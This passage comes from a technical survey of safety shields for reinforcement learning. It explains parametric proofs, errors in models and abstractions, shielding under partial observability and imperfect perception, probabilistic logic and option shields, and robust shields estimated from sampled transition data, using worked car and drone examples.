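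The shield can apply its rule correctly and still approve an unsafe action if its value for B is too high. Suppose the gap is exactly 17.35 meters and the shield approves the acceleration, but the road is damp and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². From 11 m/s, the car now needs 121/8 = 15.1 meters to stop and has only 12.1. It overshoots by about 3 meters or hits a solid obstacle at almost 5 m/s.

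If the designer knows only that B is between 4 and 5 m/s², the car will stop between 17.35 and 20.4 meters from its starting point. Reachable-set methods handle such ranges by computing a set that contains every state the system could be in after each step, given limits on the disturbances. They reject an action if the set includes an unsafe state.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* notes that when these methods are fast enough to run during operation, they guarantee safety only up to a bounded horizon, and that greater precision takes more computing time. When the dynamics are complicated, the sets also have to be larger than the true range of outcomes. Bastani warns that this overestimate grows quickly from step to step, so the check may reject a safe action. If the maneuver ends with the car stopped, however, the argument for backup policies applies again, and the limited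 horizon is no longer a problem for stationary obstacles.

### Proofs about equations of motion

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) builds a shield from a mathematical proof. The designer describes the physical system with differential equations and the controller with a short program that can choose among actions. For the car, the program can always brake, and it can accelerate if the gap to the obstacle is long enough. In the equations, position changes at rate v and speed changes at rate a, the chosen acceleration. The designer then proves that the car never passes the obstacle, however many times the controller runs.

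The central step is to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every allowed action preserves. For the car, the condition is that the gap is at least v²/(2B), the distance needed to stop from the current speed. Braking preserves it because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. Accelerating preserves it because the gap required before accelerating already includes the stopping distance from the higher speed. As long as the invariant holds, the gap can't be negative.

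KeYmaera X, a theorem-proving program, checks each step of the proof. The result holds for all positive values of A, B and T, and at every moment in continuous time, whereas a simulation with half-second steps could miss a collision between two steps. At run time, the shield only has to evaluate the formula.

A second check, the model monitor, tests whether what happened fits the equations. If it doesn't, the agent stops trying to be efficient and tries to learn how to return to a part of the state space that the model describes. Fulton and Platzer tested several versions on a simple model of adaptive cruise control and found that the agents kept the performance benefits of reinforcement learning.

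But the model monitor can detect an error too late. On the damp road, the equations predict that the car will slow from 11 to 8.5 m/s in its first half second of braking, but it slows only to 9 m/s. The monitor then detects that the model is wrong, but the car had already begun braking with 3 meters less than it needed. Fulton and Platzer write that verification gives high confidence "only if reality matches the verified model."

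A year later, Fulton and Platzer's *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaced the single model with a set of candidates. The agent may take an action only if it is safe under every candidate, and the program discards a candidate when an observation contradicts it. If the candidates for the car are B = 4 and B = 5, the shield at first requires a gap of 20.4 meters. Once the car has braked at 5 m/s², the program can discard B = 4 and reduce the required gap to 17.35 meters. One version of the algorithm prioritizes actions that help rule out candidates, such as testing the brakes early.

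This makes an error in one model harmless, provided that another model in the set is correct. If the true braking rate is 3 m/s², neither candidate is right, and the guarantee fails as before. Every state must also have at least one action that is safe under all the remaining candidates, which becomes harder to satisfy as the set grows.

Writing these models takes human work too. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes earlier methods with formal guarantees, including Fulton and Platzer's, because their agents could learn only from handcrafted variables such as position and speed, not directly from images.

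### Leaving constants open in the proof

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* replaces the finite list of candidates with a continuous range. Its main example is a train whose true acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The designer does the proof once, using symbols for the constants' upper and lower bounds. During operation, a program fills in the bounds and tightens them as measurements arrive.

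In the car example, with φ = 0 for simplicity, θ might initially be known to lie between 0.8 and 1. A braking command of 5 m/s² then guarantees a deceleration of only 4 m/s², so the required gap is 20.4 meters. If measurements raise the lower bound to 0.95, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 4.75 m/s² and the required gap falls to 18 meters. The proof must show that tighter bounds can only make the shield more permissive. Otherwise, new information could make a state unsafe after the shield had accepted it as safe.

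Measurements contain errors, so each new bound has a small probability ε of being wrong. The designer sets a total safety budget at the start, and the program subtracts ε from it for every bound it derives from measurements. When the budget runs out, the program may not derive any more bounds this way, but the shield can keep using the existing ones.

Averaging measurements reduces the safety margin needed for a given ε. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and ε is one in a million. A bound based on one measurement needs a margin of about 2.4 m/s², which is too large to be useful for the car. A bound based on the average of 25 independent measurements needs a margin of only about 0.5 m/s².

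The agent can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must make these choices without seeing the measured values. If it could take many measurements and keep only the most favorable, the probability of a wrong bound would be much higher than ε. For the same reason, the program never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle.

In a version of the train task with unknown slopes, measurements taken further back were less informative because the slope may have changed since. Small batches of recent measurements worked better on irregular tracks with accurate sensors, while larger batches worked better on smoother tracks with noisy sensors. Agents that learned how to use their budget did at least as well as the best fixed rule in both cases.

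The experiments covered two train tasks, a robot task and an airplane task. The robot has to find a bridge across a river at night with a lamp. The airplane has to avoid an intruder that might not follow the standard collision-avoidance rules. The table compares an unshielded agent, a fixed shield that never tightens its bounds, and the adaptive shield. The figures are averages over three training runs, and a higher return is better.

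| Task | Training crashes without shield | Return without shield | Return with fixed shield | Return with adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, one hill of unknown slope | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train, irregular tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train, smoother tracks | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot at the river | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Airplane and intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

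No agent crashed with either shield, during or after training. Without a shield, agents still crashed after training in every setting except the train on irregular tracks, and the airplane crashed an average of 25 times in 10,000 steps. The fixed shield reduced the agents' return, but the adaptive shield recovered most of that loss. In the river task, the fixed shield never let the robot cross, because it couldn't use new information about the bridge. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

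The shield added at most 15% to the training time. Of the 32 statements the designers had to prove, 27 needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. Finding the right equations and invariant takes expertise that is harder to measure.

All these tasks were simulations whose dynamics matched the equations in the proofs, so the absence of crashes shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. It gives little evidence of how often those assumptions hold on a real track. The theorem requires that the equations have the right form, that the true constants lie within the initial bounds, that the sensor errors are independent and follow the stated distribution, and that the system starts in a state where the invariant holds. Under these conditions, the probability of failure is at most the safety budget. In most of the tasks the budget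 was 10⁻⁷ per episode, so the risk of any failure over 10,000 episodes is at most one in a thousand.

The shield also assumes that any quantity modeled as a constant never changes. If the car learns on a dry road that θ is at least 0.95 and then drives onto ice, the shield keeps using the old bound, because bounds on constants can only become tighter. The designer could let the grip vary with position, as the slope does in the train task. But the proof then needs a limit on how quickly the grip can change along the road, and at the edge of a patch of ice it can change almost instantly.

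## Supplying the safety predicate, the abstraction and the current state

Like the braking rate, the unsafe labels, possible transitions and reported current state given to a shield can be wrong. The proofs behind the shield can't check any of them.

### Errors that approve and errors that block

The delivery drone's grid is enough to show the main kinds of error:

- **A missed unsafe label.** A crane goes up in cell 3B after someone drew the map. The shield lets the drone fly into the crane. It also does nothing to keep the drone out of neighboring cells from which a gust could carry it there.
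- **A spurious unsafe label.** The map still contains a building that the city has demolished. The shield blocks the empty cell and any cell from which the wind could force the drone into it. If the cell lies in a gap between two real buildings, the drone has to fly around the whole block.
- **A missing transition.** If the designer leaves out the gust that can push the drone from 4A into the building at 5B, the shield approves flying north from 4A. With a 5% chance of a gust, one such move in twenty ends in a crash.
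- **A spurious transition.** The designer adds gusts from the east that never occur. The shield then keeps the drone away from the eastern side of the buildings for no reason.

People are more likely to notice errors that block harmless actions, because the drone takes visible detours and earns less reward. An error that approves a harmful action may stay hidden until the accident. A missing transition can be detected when the drone makes it, because the drone arrives in a cell that the model rules out, but a missed label can't be detected this way because the model already allowed the drone to be in 3B.

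Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that, if the only requirement is to avoid unsafe states, a shield computed from a model with extra transitions is also valid for the real environment. This guarantee is generally impossible if the model lacks a real transition.

Extra transitions are no longer harmless when the agent must also reach a goal. Suppose a robot's model includes a courtyard gate that opens now and then, but the real gate is welded shut. The shield lets the robot into the courtyard because, according to the model, it will eventually get out, and the robot is trapped there. Carr and colleagues therefore require the exact set of possible transitions for this kind of specification, but not their probabilities.

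A shield can fail even when all its labels and transitions are correct if it is given the wrong current state. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the agent from ever reaching a state marked "collision", but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If a drone's vision system classifies a glass facade as open sky, the shield uses the verdict for open sky and allows the drone to keep flying.

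### Building the abstraction

Koenighofer and colleagues recommend leaving out every feature that doesn't matter for safety. For the drone, they give temperature and the target's position as examples. This can shrink the model enormously, but the designer has to judge which features matter. Temperature doesn't affect whether the drone hits a building, but it does matter if the drone must also land before its battery runs out, because a cold battery delivers less energy. The designer can still leave temperature out if the model assumes the coldest battery on every flight. A model based on a warm battery would lack the transitions in which the charge drops quickly.

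According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), the designer has to write the model in PRISM, a probabilistic modeling language that many reinforcement-learning practitioners don't know. The designer also needs expertise to find an abstraction that is small and still preserves the guarantee.

The designer also has to write a translation function, which turns each observation from the learning environment into a state of the abstract model. An error in this function can make the shield useless even if the model's labels and transitions are correct. For example, if the function numbers the grid's columns from 0 and the model numbers them from 1, the shield evaluates every action as if the drone were one column away from its actual position.

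Alshiekh and colleagues argue that building an abstraction is worth the effort because their shielded agents learned so well. But some of their abstractions were unusually simple. The one for the simulated car, for example, covered only how close the car was to a wall.

### Generating the model from the environment's code

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* removes the modeling work for one family of environments. MiniGrid is a popular library of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. The extension MiniGridSafe adds slippery tiles, "sticky" actions that sometimes repeat, and other actors that follow a list of tasks, such as going to a certain cell or following the agent. The shield itself comes from the tool Tempest, through a Python library called TempestPy. The workflow has three steps:

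1. A single command turns the environment's definition into a PRISM model. If there are other actors, the model treats them as opponents that may do anything within the rules.
2. The user states a safety property and a risk threshold, for example that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps must not exceed 5%. Tempest computes the risk of every action in every state, once, before training starts.
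3. A wrapper around the environment passes the allowed actions to the learning algorithm as a mask. If no action meets the threshold, the mask allows only the least risky ones.

The user doesn't have to write or read the PRISM model, although it is readable. No translation function is needed either, because the environment and the model use the same states.

On the slippery cliff, where the agent slips north or south with probability 0.1, shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% made the agent keep a minimum distance from the lava. A few violations still occurred, which thresholds above zero permit. In the world with the patrolling opponent, where the threshold was zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively, and its reward stayed low throughout training. These results are averages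 over five runs.

The method works because a toy world's code fully defines its dynamics, whereas a real setting such as a city street has no source code to translate. In MiniGridSafe, a program can translate the agent's movement rules into PRISM without missing a transition, unless the translator has a bug.

The paper describes plans for similar translators for other libraries, including the robot simulator Isaac Lab. A model generated from a robot simulator would be faithful to the simulator, but someone would still have to check whether the simulator reproduces everything that the robot's motors, cables and floor can do.

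### Labeling actions instead of states

In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) try to avoid the model. They observe that a shield with a list of safe states must predict the next state before it can judge an action. If the designer lists forbidden actions instead, the shield only has to check whether the proposed action is on the list for the current state. The list covers unsafe actions and actions that can never be part of an optimal solution.

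The shielding rules are short. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must balance a pole, the shield forbids moving the cart away from the direction the pole is falling once the pole has tilted more than 3 degrees. In a lane-keeping task, it forbids steering toward the nearer edge once the car is more than halfway from the center to that edge, and reverses the steering instead. In the game FlappyBird, it forbids moving away from the gap between the pipes when the bird is above or below it.

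The method replaces a model with the assumption that every unsafe action immediately earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode. An unsafe action is then never optimal, so the agent can learn to avoid similar actions that the designer forgot to list. Politowicz and colleagues also restrict their analysis to deterministic environments. Their CartPole rule doesn't strictly meet the main assumption, because an episode ends when the pole tilts 12 degrees, and one wrong push at 4 degrees doesn't tilt it that far.

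In CartPole, the shielded agent reached the optimal solution in 200 episodes, while an unshielded agent had not reached it after 500. In lane keeping, the shielded agent needed 40 episodes. The difference was smaller in FlappyBird, where the shielded agent needed 1,550 episodes and the unshielded agent needed 1,750.

Politowicz and colleagues also report better final performance than with two earlier kinds of shield, one computed from a safety game and one based on simulating ahead. But in CartPole they gave those shields a specification that covered only the pole's angle, although an episode also ends if the cart moves too far to the side. The simulation-based shield then allowed actions that led to failure. The comparison therefore mainly shows that their method handles an incomplete specification better.

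In this approach, whoever sets the thresholds has to know the dynamics or guess them. For the car heading toward the cliff, a rule such as "do not accelerate within 40 meters of the edge" would suit the dry road but not the slippery one.

A list of forbidden actions also doesn't account for the later consequences of an action. Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their shield guarantees safety for only one step, and they give the example of a vehicle that turns too late to overcome its momentum. They don't require a complete list because the agent should learn the other unsafe actions itself, but during training it learns them by failing.

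### When the agent doesn't know which state it is in

Many agents can't observe their state fully, even when their sensors work perfectly. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by adding to an MDP a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. An agent that knows all the probabilities can compute a belief, which assigns a probability to every state it might be in.

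Carr and colleagues' shield needs less information. It tracks only the belief support, the set of states that are possible given the agent's past actions and observations. After each action, the program collects every state the action could lead to from a state in the set, then removes those that don't fit the new observation.

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor with cells 1 to 5 and a stairwell at cell 6. Each move east takes it one or two cells, and a detector lights up only when the robot is in cell 5. The robot starts in cell 1. After one move east it is in cell 2 or 3, and after a second it could be in cell 3, 4 or 5. If the detector stays dark, the robot isn't in cell 5, so the support is {3, 4}. Another move east could take it from cell 4 into the stairwell, so the shield forbids that move, even though it would be safe from cell 3. The robot can still drive west or measure which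 cell it is in.

When the current state is uncertain, there must be a single action that is safe in every possible state, not just a safe action for each one. Suppose a car that can't stop comes to a fork where the bridge has collapsed on one of the two roads. In either case the other road is safe, but a driver who doesn't know which bridge is down has no action that is safe in both cases. The set of both states is therefore dangerous, and the shield has to stop the car from reaching the fork without that information.

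The shield works on sets of states, and n states can form up to 2^n sets. One of the test worlds, in which a rover must cross a grid without running out of energy, has 270 states and so about 10^81 possible sets. Carr and colleagues avoid listing them by using a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints. The solver took six seconds for the rover world and at most a few minutes for the others.

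They tested the shield in six grid worlds and trained agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm. In some runs they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or by applying it with a gradually falling probability. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over the six worlds, with at most one per episode:

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
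|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zero violation counts confirm the theorem in worlds that match the model exactly. Removing the shield gradually left some violations but worked far better than removing it suddenly, because the agent experienced the consequences of its unsafe choices a few at a time while the shield still stopped most of them.

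Carr and colleagues also gave some unshielded agents the belief support, the set of states the agent might be in, as an extra input. This sped up learning, but the agents still made unsafe choices, since the belief support doesn't include what will happen after an action.

The shield's effect on learning depended on the task. In a maze of hidden traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. In a world where the agent had to escape a faster robot, the shield rarely had to intervene, and a random shielded agent still reached the exit only 8% of the time.

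### When perception makes mistakes

The corridor robot's detector was limited, but it was never wrong. If it had even a small chance of failing to light up in cell 5, a dark detector would no longer rule out that cell. A neural network that reads camera images can confuse almost any two states, if only rarely, so the belief support stays large and the shield forbids most actions. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) make this objection to Carr and colleagues' shield, which they consider sound but possibly too conservative to be usable.

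One remedy is to have the network output a set of plausible states instead of a single one. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labeled examples to size the set so that it contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set. In a case study of an airplane that uses a camera to follow the centerline of a taxiway, this reduced the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with a shield that used only the network's best guess.

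The 95% guarantee applies to each image separately, so the chance of at least one error grows over a sequence of images, just as small risks add up under a probabilistic shield. It also assumes that the images in operation follow the same distribution as the labeled examples, but a new policy or a shield changes which parts of the taxiway the airplane visits.

The shield can also end up with no action to allow. If an image is consistent with the airplane being near either the left or the right edge, the first position may require steering right and the second steering left. Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state and suggest handing control to a person or treating the state as an early warning.

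Scarbro and Mangal instead use labeled data to compute an interval for the probability that the network gives each answer in each state. The shield allows an action only if it is safe with at least a required probability under every belief compatible with these intervals.

Suppose the corridor robot is equally likely to be in cell 3 or cell 5 before a detector reading, and the detector stays dark. The detector is always dark in cell 3, and in cell 5 it fails to light up with probability m. The probability that the robot is in cell 5 is then m/(1 + m). If the data show only that m is between 1% and 10%, this probability is between 1% and 9.1%. Driving east is harmless from cell 3 but could be fatal from cell 5, so in the worst case the move is only guaranteed to be safe with probability 90.9%. A shield that requires 95% blocks it. A shield that used a single estimate of m = 3% would calculate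 97.1% and allow the move, while a belief-support shield would block it even if m were one in a million.

With a chosen probability, the intervals contain the network's true error rates under the conditions in which the labeled images were collected. The intervals don't depend on which states the agent visits, an advantage over the conformal method. If the labeled images all show clear weather and the agent encounters fog, the true rates may lie outside the intervals. The method also requires a lot of computation. Scarbro and Mangal's version with the full guarantee handled their smaller models but not the largest ones, for which they offer an approximation that needs less computation but lacks the same guarantee.

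### Reweighting actions by their safety

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) uses uncertain sensor readings directly and replaces the sharp line between allowed and forbidden actions with a probability that each action is safe. The designer writes a few rules in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probabilities. One rule might be that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. A neural network supplies the probabilities of facts, such as 0.8 that there is an obstacle ahead. The program then calculates that accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

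The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by that action's safety, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s).

Here π is the original policy, π⁺ the shielded one, and P_π(safe | s) the average safety of the original policy in state s.

Suppose the policy goes forward with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. Going forward is safe with probability 0.2, and going left is safe with probability 0.95. The average safety is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.50. After reweighting, the policy goes forward with probability 0.12 / 0.50 = 0.24 and left with probability 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. The average safety rises to 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.76 × 0.95 = 0.77.

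Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a policy less safe, as judged by the rules. The policy's new average safety equals the old average plus the variance of the actions' safety divided by the old average, and a variance can't be negative. In the example, the variance is 0.135, and 0.50 + 0.135/0.50 = 0.77. If every action has the same probability of being safe, such as 0.2, the variance is zero and the shield changes nothing.

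The agent in the example still goes forward about a quarter of the time, which accounts for 19 of the remaining 23 percentage points of risk. A shield that blocked this action would raise the safety to 0.95. Reweighting excludes an action only if the program assigns it a safety of exactly zero, but this also means the agent always has an action available if at least one has some chance of being safe.

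The formula is also differentiable, so the learning algorithm can take the shield into account when it adjusts the policy. Yang and colleagues add a penalty for policies that are unsafe according to the rules. Because the program rates every available action, the agent can learn that an action is risky without trying it.

In the experiments, agents collected stars near fires, avoided moving ghosts in a version of Pac-Man, or drove around a racetrack without touching the grass. The sensors were neural networks with over 99% accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared their method with an unshielded agent and with a deterministic shield, which had to round every sensor reading to 0 or 1. For example, if a sensor gives a 0.4 probability of fire in a cell, the deterministic shield treats the cell as free. With noisy sensors, agents using reweighting committed 51.3% fewer violations than unshielded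 agents and 24.5% fewer than agents with the deterministic shield, and they earned slightly more reward.

The racetrack abstraction left out important information. The sensors detected nearby grass but not the car's speed, so the rules did not account for inertia. Even with perfect readings, the deterministic shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, while reweighting reduced them by 50.2%. Yang and colleagues explain that when the sensors are insufficient, an agent must be able to act slightly unsafely to learn, which the deterministic shield doesn't allow.

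The rules normally cover only the next step. To look further ahead, the designer has to add sensors and describe how the world changes, which brings back the need for a model. Yang and colleagues tried this in Pac-Man:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Size of the compiled program | Time per evaluation | Violations (normalized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
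| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | – |

Each additional step reduced the violations, but by the fourth an evaluation took so long that they report no training results.

### Judging a whole maneuver

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends the reweighting method to options without writing the dynamics into the rules. An option is a sequence of actions that the agent chooses as a unit, such as driving to the next intersection. Its safety is the expected product of the safety of its steps. If each of ten steps is safe with probability 0.99, the option is safe with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90. The shield reweights the options with the same formula as before.

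An option's safety depends on where its steps lead, and the agent has no model to predict that. Ascari and colleagues therefore train a critic, a function that estimates each option's safety from experience. After every step, the program moves the estimate towards the safety of that step multiplied by the estimated safety of the rest of the option. They prove that the exact version of this calculation has a single solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps.

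Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city in which an agent has to drive to a goal. During school hours, pedestrians block the shortest route. The agent had four options, each for driving to the next intersection in one direction. They trained the critic either in advance or during the agent's own training, and averaged the results over ten runs.

On a large map that also contained a forbidden military zone, the safe route required a long detour. With a critic trained in advance, the agent had almost no violations. With a critic that learned during the agent's training, it had 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent with the same options, and 83% fewer than an agent trained under a cost constraint. An agent with the one-step shield also had few violations, but it never learned to reach the goal.

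On a smaller map, the car repeated its previous action with probability 0.3, whatever the agent chose. The one-step rules don't include this inertia, so a one-step shield lets the car approach the pedestrians until it may be too late to brake. The option shield had 98% fewer violations than the one-step shield when its critic was trained in advance, and 75% fewer when its critic learned along the way. The critic learned a transition from experience that the designer had left out of the rules.

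Training the critic in advance requires recorded drives, while a critic that learns along the way starts with poor estimates, so it prevented fewer violations. Ascari and colleagues also assume that the rules for which cells are unsafe are correct, that the sensors have no noise and that someone has already defined suitable options. The critic can make up for missing dynamics, but if the rules omit cyclists, it will rate a street full of cyclists as safe.

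## Estimating unknown transition probabilities from data

A designer can list every state and transition correctly and still not know how likely each transition is. For example, a street map shows which building a gust could push the delivery drone into, but estimating the probability of a gust requires flying past the building many times and counting how often one occurs. A probabilistic shield that treats this estimate as exact can approve actions whose true risk exceeds its threshold.

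### How a small error grows

The total variation distance measures the error in a model's prediction for one step. It is the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any set of next states. If gusts occur 5% of the time and the model uses 4.9%, the distance is 0.001.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues work out the effect over many steps in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They imagine the real environment and the model running side by side with the same policy. If the distance between their transition probabilities is at most η at every step, one can link the random draws so that the two runs separate with probability at most η per step, and so at most hη over h steps. As long as the runs have not separated, either both have reached an unsafe state or neither has, so the real risk and the predicted risk over h steps differ by at most hη.

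With η = 0.001 and a horizon of 20 steps, the predicted risk can be off by 0.02, which is twice a risk threshold of 0.01. The error comes close to this limit if the model leaves out a fatal gust that has a probability of 0.001 at every step. The predicted risk over 20 steps is then zero, while the real risk is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. Keeping the error within a tenth of the threshold would require η to be at most 0.00005.

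Over an infinite horizon, the factor h becomes the expected number of steps until the agent is in an unsafe state or safe forever. The paper's general bound on this number is N/p^N, where N is the number of states (including those of the safety automaton) and p is the smallest transition probability. For N = 10 and p = 0.1, the bound is 10^11 steps. The true number is usually far smaller, but the designer would have to show that separately.

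### From counts to intervals

If an action led to a crash in k of n trials, k/n is the natural estimate of its crash probability. A confidence interval adds a margin around this estimate, wide enough that the interval contains the true probability except with a small failure probability τ.

The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which states that the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by c or more with probability at most e^(−2c²n). *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) sets this expression equal to the permitted failure probability and solves for c. Allowing for errors in both directions gives

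c = √(ln(2/τ) / (2n)).

A shield needs all its intervals to be correct. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. For 95% joint confidence in a model with 10,000 transitions, each interval can therefore have a failure probability of 0.05/10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁶.

For safety, the most important case is often a transition that nobody has observed. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the count, has a simple upper limit u in this case. It is the probability at which n trials without the event would themselves be a τ/2 coincidence:

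(1 − u)^n = τ/2.

To lower u to 0.001, the designer needs n = ln(2.5 × 10⁻⁶)/ln(0.999), or about 12,900 trials of that one action in which the event never occurs. Hoeffding's margin is equally wide for rare and common events, so shrinking it to 0.001 would take about 6.4 million trials.

If each action has four possible outcomes, 10,000 transitions belong to 2,500 combinations of state and action. Trying each combination 12,900 times takes about 32 million trials, or about a year of continuous flying for a drone that makes one move per second.

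Higher confidence requires relatively few extra trials. Cutting the joint failure probability from 5% to 0.5% raises the 12,900 trials to only about 15,200, because the number of trials depends logarithmically on the failure probability. But lowering the limit on the unseen transition from 0.001 to 0.0001 takes ten times as many trials.

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares several kinds of confidence interval and finds that Clopper-Pearson is narrower than its main competitor when the observed frequency is near 0 or 1. It also saves data by using the model's structure. An action with only one possible outcome needs no trials, and an action with two needs only one interval, since the probabilities add up to 1. Together, these improvements cut the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

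### Planning against the worst case

An MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain sets is called a robust MDP. To compute risks in it, the program assumes that an adversary picks the most harmful probabilities that the sets allow. If U(s, a) is the set for action a in state s, the recursion for the lowest achievable risk becomes

x(s, h) = min over actions a of [ max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · x(s′, h − 1) ].

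If the sets contain the true probabilities, the result is never below the true risk, because the truth is one of the adversary's options.

With intervals, the adversary's best choice is easy to find. The program first gives every next state its lowest permitted probability, then distributes the remainder, starting with the most dangerous state and filling each one up to its upper limit. Suppose a move takes the drone to an open street with probability 70–95%, to a courtyard with probability 4–20%, and into a wall with probability 1–5%. The lower limits add up to 75%. Of the remaining 25 percentage points, 4 go to the wall, 16 to the courtyard and 5 to the street. If the later risk is 10% from the courtyard and zero from the street, the worst-case risk is 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 7%.

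In the drone's grid, flying north from 3A had a two-step risk of 0.25% when the designer knew that gusts had a probability of 5%. Suppose the designer instead observes gusts in 5% of the trials in each cell and uses Hoeffding's margin with τ = 5 × 10⁻⁶:

| Trials per action | Interval for a gust | Worst-case risk of flying north | Verdict with a threshold of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% to 30.4% | 9.2% | Blocked |
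| 1,000 | 0% to 13.0% | 1.7% | Allowed |
| 20,000 | 3.2% to 6.8% | 0.5% | Allowed |

The action is the same in all three rows. The shield blocks it in the first only because there is too little data.

The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes this step-by-step recursion for models in which the adversary chooses separately for every state and action. This makes the computation easy but the result more pessimistic, because the adversary can put the strongest permitted gust next to every building at once, while chance errors in the data would rarely all be in the same direction.

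### Events that never appear in the data

The upper limit on the probability of an unseen transition stays above zero, however many trials are run. An event with a probability of one in a million has a 98.7% chance of not appearing in 12,900 trials. A shield that must allow no risk therefore can't use samples alone to determine which transitions are possible.

The same problem affects infinite horizons. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) explain it with a coin in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. A coin with any chance of heads will eventually land heads if it is tossed forever, but no finite series of tails can show whether heads is possible. Over a finite horizon, the problem is milder, because an overlooked transition with a probability below 0.001 adds at most 0.02 to the risk over 20 steps.

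One remedy is to assume that every transition that exists has at least some minimum probability, p_min. For each action, the program adds up the lower limits on the probabilities of the transitions it has observed. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, too little probability is left for another transition, so the program can conclude, with the chosen confidence, that it has observed them all. If p_min is 0.01 and an action always has the same outcome, this takes about 1,280 trials at the same failure probability as before.

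The designer has to justify p_min without the data. A valve that jams on average once in 10,000 openings violates the assumption that p_min = 0.01, but it has an 88% chance of not jamming in 1,280 openings, in which case the program would wrongly rule out jamming.

### A shield built from samples

To build their shield, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues first sample every action in every state of a simulator and use the counts to compute Clopper-Pearson intervals for the transition probabilities. They then compute the lowest worst-case risk in each state and use it in a risk budget like the one for known models, except that the budget must be sufficient for every set of probabilities the intervals allow.

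They prove that if all the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits stays within the risk limit in the real environment. Their experiments used a joint confidence of 95%. With a risk limit of 5%, the chance of a violation in an episode is then at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%, taking into account randomness in both the data and the episode. But misleading data would affect every later episode, so violations could come in clusters.

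The paper also bounds how much reward the agent loses because of the uncertainty. Suppose the shield overestimates a safe policy's risk by e and so rejects it. The agent can still follow that policy in most runs if it follows a more cautious one, whose worst-case risk is κ below the limit, in the rest. The cautious policy is needed in a fraction e/(κ + e) of the runs, which is a third when e = 0.02 and κ = 0.04. This fraction shrinks as more data reduces e.

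The experiments covered three environments with two variants each. In the first, an agent fills a media buffer at a slow or fast rate and must limit either how often it uses the fast rate or a "danger level" that the fast rate tends to raise. In the second, an agent crosses a 15 × 15 grid containing bombs, where one move in ten goes astray. One variant lets it touch a bomb if it reaches a medic within ten steps and stays there for another step. The third is Pac-Man with one ghost, with or without slippery moves. The Pac-Man safety model leaves out the coins, which can be arranged in up to 2^28 ways, and this reduces it to 4,624 states.

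For each environment, they compared a shield that used the exact probabilities, a shield that used point estimates, and two robust shields. One robust shield knew the transition graph, meaning which transitions exist, and the other had to infer it from p_min. The three shields without exact probabilities used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. In the 15 × 15 grid with five actions, 20,000 samples per pair add up to 22.5 million simulated moves.

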